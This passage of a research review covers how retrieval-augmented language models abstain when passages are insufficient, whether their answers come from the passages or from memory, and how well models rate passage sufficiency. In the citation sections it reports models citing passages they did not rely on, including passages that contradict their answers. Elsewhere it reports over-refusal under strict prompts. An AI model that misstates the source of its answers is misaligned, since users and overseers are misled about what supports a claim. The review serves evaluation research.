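### Why the two patterns point in opposite directions

The studies could disagree partly because they measure abstention on different sets of questions. The 2024 abstention rates combine cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence, while the 17.1% and 56.4% are for unanswerable questions only. But across all 1,000 *Minecraft* questions, the abstention rate still rises from about 12% to 19% with a single search.

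The scoring of denials matters more. Joren and colleagues told their grading model to put "invalid question" in the same category as "I don't know", so they may have counted many denials as abstentions. Denials made up 32.4% of the responses to unanswerable *Minecraft* questions without passages and 13.8% after one search. If denials count as abstentions, the mean abstention rate rises from 49.5% to 70.2%, instead of from 17.1% to 56.4%. Retrieval still increases abstention, but by about half as much.

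Newer models probably don't explain the change either. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, and its rate of correct abstention rose from 17.7% to 73.7%. Across all 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found no significant association between release date and correct abstention after one search. They did not test the same models as the earlier study, so differences between models could still explain some of the change.

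The two studies roughly agree on how often models decline when the passages fall short. With insufficient passages, the five models from 2024 abstained on an average of 59% of the hand-labelled examples, close to the 56.4% average on *Minecraft*. The studies differ most on how often models abstain with no passages. The 2024 models' rates ranged from 34.4% to 100%, while the newer test's averages were 9.4% on answerable questions and 17.1% on unanswerable ones.

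The questions can explain much of that difference. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, and Joren and colleagues suggest that this is why Gemini always abstained without passages. A question about this year's events makes it fairly obvious that a model's memory may be out of date. The *Minecraft* questions lack such cues, because Thakur and colleagues rejected any question containing words such as "new" or "recently", or a month or year. Models have also learned a lot about *Minecraft*, so they can easily make up a plausible number of armour points.

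Passages can help a model decline by showing that a name is missing. If a passage lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, the model can detect that copper is not on the list. Most of the unanswerable questions probably involve a missing name, since they come from pages about things that were added to the game later. A simple word-based classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.80 in separating answerable from unanswerable questions when given the item names, but only 0.57 without them. A missing name is easier to detect than a missing link between two familiar names, which limits how far the high abstention rates apply to multi-hop questions.

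The prompts probably contributed too. On the *Minecraft* questions, the prompt required the model to refuse if it lacked the answer, both with and without passages. In the earlier study, the printed prompt for questions with passages gave no such instruction, and the paper does not print the large models' closed-book prompt. If that closed-book prompt told models they could say "I don't know", some of the fall in abstention came from omitting that instruction when passages were added.

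In one comparison in the earlier paper, Joren and colleagues kept the invitation to abstain fixed, telling a small Mistral model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, both with and without passages. Adding passages lowered its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue but raised it slightly on HotpotQA, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Wrong answers fell on both datasets. The direction of the change in abstention therefore depended on the questions, even with the same model and instruction. This fits the view that question design is the main cause and the prompt is second, but only a test of the same models on both kinds of question would settle it.

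### How much an instruction can do

The wording of a prompt can make models decline almost all unanswerable questions, but they then decline more answerable ones too. Thakur and colleagues tested the RefusalBench prompt, which restricts the model to the supplied context, on a sample of their own questions, with one passage per question. Six open models, in nine configurations, declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under a prompt that let them use their own knowledge.

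Many of those extra refusals were correct under the stricter rule. The single passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of the answerable cases, so a model that followed the prompt had to decline many of the others. These refusals count as over-refusal only if the developer wants the model to answer from memory.

A prompt template alone can have a large effect on abstention. Abstain-R1 is a small model trained to say "I don't know" and to name the missing information. Thakur and colleagues gave its developers' prompt template to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model before that training. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, but the model then attempted only 75.9% of the answerable questions.

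It is less clear why an instruction worked so much better here than for the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested, which still answered at least 40.0% of the insufficient examples. The passages in their examples often contain all the names in the question and lack only a connecting fact, and many of their models were smaller. Both differences would make it harder to detect that evidence is missing, and an instruction to decline does not help a model that fails to detect this.

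### Passages that look more relevant

Models tend to abstain less when the passages look more like an answer. Each *Minecraft* question opens with a short scenario, such as the player jumping the horse, which steers the search towards familiar pages. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenario, all ten models they tested correctly abstained more often, with the average rising from 50.9% to 57.4%. The models still attempted almost exactly as many answerable questions.

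Efforts to improve the search had a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues compared 12 models using a standard search that combined word matching with vector similarity. They then had one model rewrite the question into better search queries and another reorder the results by relevance. Mean accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from 70.1% to 71.4%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. All 12 models moved in the same direction, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. Plain word matching gave the highest rate of correct abstention, at 59.4%, perhaps because it returns fewer passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

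Models also seem to abstain correctly less often when given more text. For 11 models, correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% when the models could request further searches. Repeated search changes both the amount of text and the queries, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Across all 40 configurations, repeated search significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 and raised accuracy by less than one point.

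For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked for the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game's developers added after the cut-off. The creature has twelve archetypes. Without passages, the model made up three. With five passages, none of which mentioned the creature, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, answered that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

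### Thinking and model size

Longer reasoning does not reliably help. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, its refusal accuracy improved by less than one point. On the *Minecraft* questions with one search, thinking raised the average rate of correct abstention by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven, for an overall average change of −0.9 points.

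Without passages, thinking reduced correct abstention by an average of 14 points. More than half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed, as if the models had inferred that an item they had never heard of wasn't real. If denials count as abstentions, the reduction disappears. Thakur and colleagues did not tell the models in the prompt that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, or test whether doing so would reduce the denials.

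The same scoring choice changes the ranking of models. After one search, Command A abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1%. If replies denying that the item exists also count, the figures rise to 72.0% and 73.9%. The stricter score is the better measure of whether a user gets an honest reply, but the lenient score may be a better measure of whether a model notices that something is wrong. The lenient score also counts replies that deny the item exists and then guess.

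Larger models are better at answering but not clearly better at declining. Among the 20 open models in the *Minecraft* test, accuracy on answerable questions rose with total size (a rank correlation of 0.60), but correct abstention was not significantly correlated with size (−0.24). In the results of Muhamed and colleagues, the effect of size varied by model family. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5 up to 72 billion. The Qwen3 models improved with size in the test by Chen and colleagues, but this improvement did not carry over to *Minecraft*. There, without thinking, the 4-billion-parameter version abstained correctly on 50.7% of the unanswerable questions and the 235-billion-parameter version on 51.7%.

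## Does a right answer come from the passages or from memory?

A model can answer correctly even when the passages lack the answer, because it may have learned the answer in training. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the system's policy is to answer only from the passages or to answer whenever it can, from the passages or from memory.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained the answer and whether the model could give it without them. The table shows what each policy requires in the four resulting cases.

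| | The model remembers the answer | The model does not remember the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | Both policies: answer | Both policies: answer from the passages |
| Insufficient evidence | "Answer only from the passages": abstain. "Answer if you can": answer from memory | Both policies: abstain |

The policies differ only when the passages are insufficient but the model can answer from memory. This happened on 1% of Natural Questions for Llama 2 7B and on 18% of TriviaQA for Llama 2 13B, where the first policy would leave 1,978 such questions unanswered. For 24% to 43% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, neither the passages nor the model's memory had the answer, so a system should abstain under either policy.

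The table does not show what a model should do when sufficient passages contradict its memory. Under the first policy, a model given the old article that lists eight food allergens should answer "eight" even if it remembers the ninth. The second policy does not specify which source the model should follow.

The instruction "Answer if you can" is also harder to follow, because the model has to judge its own memory as well as the passages. On the benchmark used in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), closed-book answers were wrong about as often as they were right. At that rate, a model that always fell back on memory would add about one wrong answer for every right one.

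### Why accuracy does not measure judgement

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The passages are sufficient for 60 of them, and the model remembers the answers to 15 of the other 40. Assume also that it always reads sufficient passages correctly and that its guesses are always wrong. Three systems built on this model would score as follows:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
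| Judges perfectly, answers only from the passages | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Judges perfectly, answers if it can | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Never checks, always answers | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The system that never checks its passages gets as many right answers as one with perfect judgement, and more than the second system. A training reward that counts only right answers therefore does not penalise the failure to check. Selective accuracy would identify the system that never checks, but it would not show whether the second system had examined its passages or had only known which answers it remembered.

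Real systems with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Cartridges++* (2026) compares ways of compressing a long document into a smaller store of a model's internal state. In one test, the questions were about documents other than the one loaded, and the prompt did not mention abstaining. Models using a method called Cartridges abstained on at most 10% of the questions, while those using the full document, no document, or either of two other compression methods abstained on 36–98%. The gap between Cartridges and one of the other methods remained large even when the two were about equally accurate.

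### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues found that three large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient evidence, though the detailed results run from 33.3% to 61.4%. Gemma 27B was right on only 6.9% of such questions in FreshQA and 10.1% in MuSiQue, but did much better in HotpotQA.

They examined these answers and gave eight explanations:

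| Explanation | How the answer can be right |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | A guess has a 50% chance |
| Few possible answers | A guess has some chance |
| Fragments of a chain | The model infers a link that the passages don't state |
| Part of a chain | The model remembers the missing fact |
| Too many hops | The model manages a long piece of reasoning |
| Ambiguous question | The model guesses the intended meaning |
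| Rating error | The judge mislabelled the passages or the answer |
| Known closed-book | The model remembers the whole answer |

A right answer can come partly from the passages and partly from the model's memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom. A model that remembers the sitcom's cast can supply the missing role, even if it could not have named anyone in the film without the passages.

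Another question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Most readers would infer that it does without noticing, so the "insufficient" label depends on a strict reading of the definition. A third question is how many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The passages apparently include lists of events and winners, which are difficult to cross-reference but may be sufficient for a patient reader.

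Rating errors could account for a large part of the MuSiQue result. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions labelled insufficient and 83.4% of those labelled sufficient. A check by MuSiQue's creators suggests that the judge labelled too many sets of passages insufficient. If half of the "insufficient" sets were in fact sufficient, and GPT-4o got the same 83.4% of those right, it would have been right on only about 39% of the rest. On 52 human-labelled insufficient examples, the five models tested were right 7.7–23.1% of the time. Those examples were deliberately difficult, so they probably understate the rate for ordinary questions.

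GPT-4o had the highest rate of right answers on insufficient evidence in all of these comparisons, which fits a later finding that the GPT-4o family relies heavily on memory. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimates how strongly a model's own knowledge, a user's claim and a document each affect its chance of answering correctly. Across 54 pairings of models and datasets, the model's own knowledge accounted for an average of 44.3% of the combined effect, with averages of 77.1% for the GPT-4o family and 37.7% for the Llama family.

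Joren and colleagues believe that prior knowledge explains most of the right answers, but they report that many cases, without saying how many, remain after they remove the questions a model answers correctly closed-book. This filter misses memorized answers when the model abstains closed-book. In the test where Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every closed-book question, the filter would have removed nothing, regardless of how many answers the model had memorized.

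Their prompt restricted the models to the search results, which follows the first policy, but their stated ideal follows the second. A model that answered correctly from memory therefore met the ideal but violated the prompt.

### Following an instruction and weighing evidence

In another experiment, a model followed the instruction so closely that it gave no answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed (4-bit) version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known people and places. The prompt told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs.

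| Condition | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages from the search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

Abstaining on every question with off-topic passages is a serious failure if the instruction is "answer if you can", since the model knew most of the answers, but it is exactly right if the instruction is "answer only from the passages". The same applies to some of the questions the model answered correctly closed-book but not with real search results. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers closed-book but replied "Not enough information" when the search didn't return the relevant passage.

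Fasolino concludes that the passages replace the model's knowledge instead of competing with it. The experiment cannot establish this, because the instruction changed along with the passages. The closed-book prompt invited the model to use its knowledge, while the prompt with passages forbade it. A better test would keep the off-topic passages and change only the instruction. The 147 runs also cover only 37 distinct questions and one small model.

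Other models did answer from memory when given an irrelevant document, if the prompt allowed it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) told four models to use a relevant document if they had one and otherwise to answer from knowledge. For example, a model given only the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and asked for the capital of France was expected to answer "Paris". Three of the models answered as expected in at least 92% of such runs, and the fourth, which sometimes refused, did so in 81–82%. The models were different from those in Fasolino's test and the facts were very easy, but the result suggests that the wording of the prompt caused much of the abstention in that test.

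To abstain in that test, the model still had to detect that the passages did not answer the question, but it could do so just by noticing that they were off topic. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, made this harder by using passages that the search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The same version of Llama, told to use only the context, answered 3.0% of such questions from Natural Questions and 3.6% from HotpotQA. The 12 models tested by Chen and colleagues did far worse, answering at least 40.0% of the insufficient examples.

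The format may have helped, since every reply in Setiawan's test had to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain". The passages were also easier to judge, because Setiawan removed all the supporting passages and any text containing the answer, while many of Chen and colleagues' examples lack only one of several linked facts.

Setiawan then put back one supporting passage with the answer changed. In a passage about a song, for instance, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. Llama now answered 82.7% of the Natural Questions examples and 47.0% of those from HotpotQA. Explicitly instructing it to abstain if the context was insufficient lowered these rates to 74.3% and 27.9%.

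Setiawan counts all these answers as failures, but the altered passage is sufficient evidence even though it is false, so a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would still answer "Anne Archer". To reject the passage, a model would have to compare it with its memory, and the three small models in the study answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly closed-book. The test therefore shows that instructions about sufficiency do not protect against false passages, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that had the right answer in memory would reject the passage.

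Larger models sometimes point out that a passage conflicts with their memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates in passages and gave them to models of several sizes. In about a quarter of the records, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the false date, the date from memory and an objection to the source. The 7-billion-parameter version produced one such answer, and smaller versions produced none. When the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, the 14-billion-parameter model gave that year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high", so its answer did not depend on the passages alone.

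### How researchers separate the two sources

The simplest method is to ask the question closed-book and remove it if the model answers correctly. Sun and colleagues ask several times and treat an answer as known if the share of correct replies passes a threshold, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses. They acknowledge that a different prompt could give a different result. The method also misses partial knowledge. In the *Claudine's Return* example, a model could fail the whole question closed-book and still have memorized the fact that the passages lack. Researchers would have to ask about each hop separately to rule this out.

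A model that passes a closed-book test may still take its answer from the passages when it has them. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages. When they changed the relevant facts in the passages, the model followed the changed version in 191 cases.

Testing a model on invented facts, such as NeoQA's fictional news, rules out recall, but the model can still guess, and its general knowledge helps it fill gaps in a plausible story. Real systems can also answer from either memory or the passages. Researchers cannot use invented facts to learn when a model would rely on memory over the passages, because it has no memory of those facts.

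Questions about events after a model's training cut-off can use real facts, but developers do not always publish the cut-off, and new models soon learn the events. Thakur and colleagues checked whether models had learned the later pages in their *Minecraft* test by comparing accuracy on questions from those pages. Models with undisclosed cut-offs did no better than the reference models, so there was no sign that they had learned the pages. The check has to be repeated for each new model, and a model could have learned a few of the facts without noticeably raising its average accuracy.

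Altering the passages gives a more direct test, because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. Abbas and colleagues take a number, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and its passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask again. They count the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard most cases where the model gives neither number or both.

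By this measure, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates depend on how the passages are altered. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

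The rate also depends on the size of the change. For the same model, it was 4.6% for dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% for dates moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage carefully and still sensibly reject an absurd date. So the method measures resistance to contradiction, but it cannot show whether the original answer came from the passages or from memory when the two agreed.

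### Internal traces of copying and recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy* (January 2026), Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson looked for an internal signal that controls whether a model copies an answer from its context or recalls one. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same wrong answer. For example, a model asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica) might see a sentence that places the ridge in the Americas, or one that describes the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The first gives the model an answer to copy, while the second is irrelevant to the question.

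They averaged the model's internal activations for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model was answering pushed the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushed the model towards copying.

Adding the vector to push models towards recall worked well in some of them. When given a misleading passage, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer to questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Adding the vector at the best layer raised its accuracy to 66%, but the smaller OLMo-2-1B reached only 25%.

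Copying from the passage was easier to cause than recall from memory. A small intervention at any of three positions in the prompt caused copying, with little loss of fluency. Causing recall took an intervention about ten times as strong, which worked only at the wrong answer's position in the passage and made the text noticeably less fluent. If this also holds in larger models, it would help explain why a plausible false passage so easily overrides what a model knows.

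Researchers cannot yet use this result to identify the source of an ordinary answer, because a vector that changes the source when added may not show which source the model would have used without it. The study also used only models with one or two billion parameters, and synthetic sentences instead of real search results. Its prompt included an instruction never to say "don't know", so the experiment tested the choice between copying and recall, but not abstention.

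### Citations for remembered answers

Many RAG systems ask the model to cite a passage for each claim, but the citation doesn't always show where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model also relied on the passage. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from prior belief and then finds a passage to match. They report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, though Abbas and colleagues note that the 57% figure came from a condition designed to provoke post-rationalization.

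*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports lower rates from a newer test, which pastes four words into a passage otherwise unrelated to a claim and checks whether the model then cites the passage. The baseline model did so in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions and 14.8% on HAGRID, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth. It never cited a control passage. The rate varies too much between datasets for a figure from one of them to describe a model in general.

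Models also cite passages that contradict their answers. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the altered passages gave the year as 1866. A reader would assume that the model had found its answer in the cited passages.

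Abbas and colleagues then tried to catch these claims with an entailment checker, but it did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support the claim even though the answer didn't come from it.

That argument holds for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result. After the alteration, none of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 remembered claims contained the claimed number, while 96.5% of the passages cited for claims taken from the passages did. Searching the cited passages for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker failed because it did not detect the changed numbers. In normal use, where passages and memory usually agree, even a perfect checker could not determine which one the model had used.

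Models may produce such citations because they choose them separately from the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of one 8-billion-parameter model and found that shallow cues drive its citations, in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

### Asking the model which source it used

Afendulev and colleagues asked models, after they had answered, whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. A model could respond by rereading the document to check whether it supports the answer, or by using information retained from when it produced the answer.

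To find out which, they edited each model's cache, the internal vectors that it stores for each token and uses to produce later ones. First, they removed or replaced the document's vectors after the model had answered. This never changed the source that the models reported, even though the models could quote the replacement document. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document saying that Paris is the capital of France.

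They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run to the other. The reported source changed to match the run the vectors came from in every eligible case, for all four models. So the report depends on information stored while the model was answering, which is some reason to think models could report their sources accurately.

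The general accuracy of these reports is still unknown. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model's answer and reported source matched what they expected, and most of their tests used one-sentence documents about simple facts. The stored information might also record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. For example, a model given a document that correctly names Paris reports "context" as its source, even though it would have answered "Paris" without the document.

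## How well do models rate their passages when asked?

A developer can ask a model whether its passages are good enough to answer from, or how likely its answer is to be right. One rating can correctly be high while the other is low. If the *Parasite* passages lack the director's year of birth and the model answers "1969" from memory, the answer is right even though the passages are insufficient. With the outdated article on food allergens, the passages are sufficient but the answer is wrong. So even a model that rated its answers perfectly would not always reveal whether evidence was missing.

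### What the prompts ask

Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the model reason before it labels the passages. The model lists the smaller questions it needs to answer, including any assumptions in the original question and any arithmetic. It then answers them one by one, writes an explanation, and ends with a 1 if the passages are sufficient and a 0 if they aren't. The prompt also gives the date of the question, which matters for questions about "this year".

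One version of the prompt includes a worked example that asks what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passages identify the publisher as the British Railways Board and give its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the correct label is 1.

Other prompts are much shorter. *The RAT* (2026) uses one that allows only "Yes" or "No", with no explanation. Chen and colleagues also ask a yes-or-no question, but they compute a graded score from the model's probabilities instead of generating a reply. The score is log(P(yes)/P(no)), where P is the probability the model gives to each word as the next one. Their prompt lets the model combine facts from several documents but not guess beyond them.

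Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, asks the model "how well do these passages support answering the question", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. This is different from asking whether anything is missing. If the passages contain three of the four facts that a question needs, the model could reasonably answer 0.75 even though the evidence is insufficient.

Self-RAG, a 2024 method by Asai and colleagues, trains a model to produce "reflection tokens" that assess its passages and its own output. Chen and colleagues tested only the tokens that mark a passage as relevant or irrelevant. They scored each passage separately and kept the highest score, so the result reflects the relevance of a single passage rather than the passages together.

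Two other methods have the model rate its answer. In P(True), the model judges whether an answer it has produced is true. Joren and colleagues sample 20 answers to each question and ask for the judgement five times. In P(Correct), the model gives its two most likely answers with a probability for each. Joren and colleagues use P(Correct) for the commercial models because it takes far fewer calls.

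### Accuracy on 115 examples

Joren and colleagues used their 115 hand-labelled examples to test several methods of judging whether retrieved passages are sufficient. Two of the methods require the correct answer in advance, so a deployed system could not use them.

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no worked example | No | 87.0% |
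| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge | No | 87.8% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Checking whether the answer's wording appears | Yes | 80.9% |

The test is small. Gemini made 8 mistakes with the worked example and 15 without it, so the example's apparent benefit is a net difference of 7 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 93.0% figure runs from about 87% to 96%. The 8 mistakes were evenly split between accepting insufficient passages and rejecting sufficient ones.

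Joren and colleagues tried to make the examples difficult, for instance by including passages that mention the person or place in the question but don't answer it. But the wording check's precision and recall imply that only about seven of the insufficient examples contained the correct answer's wording. In most of the others, a judge could have succeeded by noticing that nothing in the passages looked like an answer.

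### The same prompt on larger datasets

The prompt did worse in most larger tests. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran it on GPT-4o with one worked example. They first removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without passages, so that its memory of the answers could not affect its judgments. Accuracy was 87.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.0% on HotpotQA, two multi-hop benchmarks, but only 59.5% on the full MuSiQue set, where about half the examples have insufficient passages. The low MuSiQue accuracy is another reason to doubt the estimate that 55.4% of the benchmark's answerable questions have insufficient passages, because Gemini produced that estimate with the same prompt.

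In September 2026, Chen and colleagues used their matched pairs to test the prompt on GPT-6 Luna and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They also asked the small model their short yes-or-no question and scored its probabilities. The table shows pairwise accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | GPT-6 Luna, full prompt | 1.5B model, full prompt | 1.5B model, yes/no probability | Self-RAG relevance (7B) | 1.5B model, P(True) |
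|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.799 | 0.539 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.670 |
| IIRC | 0.813 | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.688 | 0.607 |
| NeoQA | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.500 | 0.644 | 0.520 |
| HotpotQA | 0.764 | 0.521 | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.590 |
| MuSiQue | 0.788 | 0.514 | 0.569 | 0.759 | 0.571 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.864 | 0.567 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.854 |
| Mean | 0.784 | 0.540 | 0.664 | 0.746 | 0.635 |

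GPT-6 Luna's score of 0.784 is probably not the best that current models can do. Luna is OpenAI's cheapest line, although Chen and colleagues call it a frontier model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the previous generation's Luna as "a fast and affordable model" and Sol as the flagship. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives GPT-5.6 Luna 52 points on an index of general ability and GPT-6 Astra 61. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.6 Luna, so it may be closer to Astra.

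The full prompt barely helped the small model, even though writing out the reasoning took a median of 5.6 seconds per example, compared with 0.03 seconds for the yes-or-no probability. The high scores on new Wikipedia articles are weak evidence that models can rate their passages, because simple word coverage does about as well there.

Chen and colleagues also scored only the pairs whose halves match on one such cue. Luna's accuracy fell on all four datasets where they did this.

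| Pairs kept | Luna, all pairs | Luna, matched pairs | 1.5B yes/no probability, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, equal minimum word coverage | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.619 |
| MuSiQue, answer's wording in both halves | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.564 |
| IIRC, equal number of passages | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.599 |
| NeoQA, equal number of supporting articles | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.112 |

The small model scored 0.112 on NeoQA, far below chance, rating the insufficient set higher in about 89% of pairs. The insufficient set was nearly always larger, so the model may have been more likely to answer "yes" when given more text. Luna scored only 0.567 on the same pairs.

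### What a score of 0.784 means

For a judge that gives only yes-or-no labels, pairwise accuracy equals ordinary label accuracy over the pairs. Let *L*₊ be 1 if the judge labels the sufficient half of a pair "sufficient" and 0 if it doesn't, and define *L*₋ the same way for the insufficient half. There are three possible results:

- The labels are 1 and 0, so the order is correct and the pair scores 1.
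- The labels are equal, so the pair is a tie and scores ½.
- The labels are 0 and 1, so the order is reversed and the pair scores 0.

One formula covers all three:

score = (1 + *L*₊ − *L*₋)/2 = [*L*₊ + (1 − *L*₋)]/2

The expression in square brackets counts the correct labels in the pair, since *L*₊ should be 1 and *L*₋ should be 0. Dividing by two gives the share that are correct, and averaging over all pairs gives the label accuracy. So Luna's 0.784 means 78.4% of its labels were right, if we count each example once for every pair it belongs to and weight the six datasets equally.

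Luna's score of 0.784 counts a tie, where both halves of a pair get the same label, as half correct. The share of pairs with both labels right is therefore 0.784 − *t*/2, where *t* is the share of ties. Luna's labels tied on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, but the average can't be higher than about 43%, or the shares would add up to more than 100%. Luna therefore labelled both halves correctly in 57–65% of pairs and got both wrong in at most 9%. The score doesn't show whether the label in tied pairs was usually "sufficient", which would lead to unsupported answers, or "insufficient", which would lead to over-refusal.

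A graded score can rank examples well but still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to the sufficient passages in a geography pair and 0.7 to the insufficient ones, then gives 0.4 and 0.2 to those in a sport pair. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a deployed system needs a single threshold for all questions, and every threshold gets at least one of these four examples wrong. A threshold of 0.8 rejects the sufficient sport passages, and a threshold of 0.3 accepts the insufficient geography passages. The best achievable accuracy is 75%, lower than Luna's.

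RINSE, Chen and colleagues' own graded scorer, averaged 0.837. It ranks the pairs better than Luna's labels do, but that does not show that it would make better decisions about when to answer. Luna might also have ranked the pairs better with graded scores, which would have broken many of the ties.

The small model's improvement from 0.540 to 0.664 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of it probably comes from replacing labels with a graded score. But Chen and colleagues also changed the wording, removed the written reasoning and shortened the passages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

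### Why 93% and 78% can both hold

Gemini's 93.0% and Luna's 78.4% are both shares of correct labels, so pairwise scoring doesn't explain the gap. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it, since the confidence interval for Gemini's score only goes down to about 87%.

Differences in the examples are probably the main reason for the gap between Gemini and Luna. GPT-4o's accuracy with one prompt varied by more than that gap across datasets, from 59.5% to 87.8%. Most of the insufficient examples in the 115-example test did not contain the answer's wording, while Chen and colleagues' pairs include many near misses, such as the SQuAD 2.0 questions with decoys.

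The labels also differ in quality. People labelled the 115 examples according to the definition in the prompt, while most of Chen and colleagues' labels come from how the datasets were built. Wrong labels lower even a perfect judge's expected score. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters for Luna, which may have removed the evidence from some sufficient examples.

Luna may also be a worse judge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this seems less likely because Luna is about two years newer. Running both models on the same examples would show whether it is.

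### When judges disagree

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) compared several judges on the same passages, retrieved for questions asked during a conversation. Each judge saw the correct answer and only had to reply "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether the passages supported it, which is easier than judging sufficiency in a deployed system.

Even so, the two larger judges, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, agreed on only 70% of 4,290 sets of passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.74 when Kochergin and Konovalov left out the sets that either judge had called "partial". Much of the disagreement was therefore about incomplete evidence.

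Smaller models were too lenient. As a check, Kochergin and Konovalov paired each question with passages retrieved for a different conversation on the same broad subject, which should have been easy to reject. Qwen3-14B accepted none of these sets and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, while four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters accepted 6.8–30.7%.

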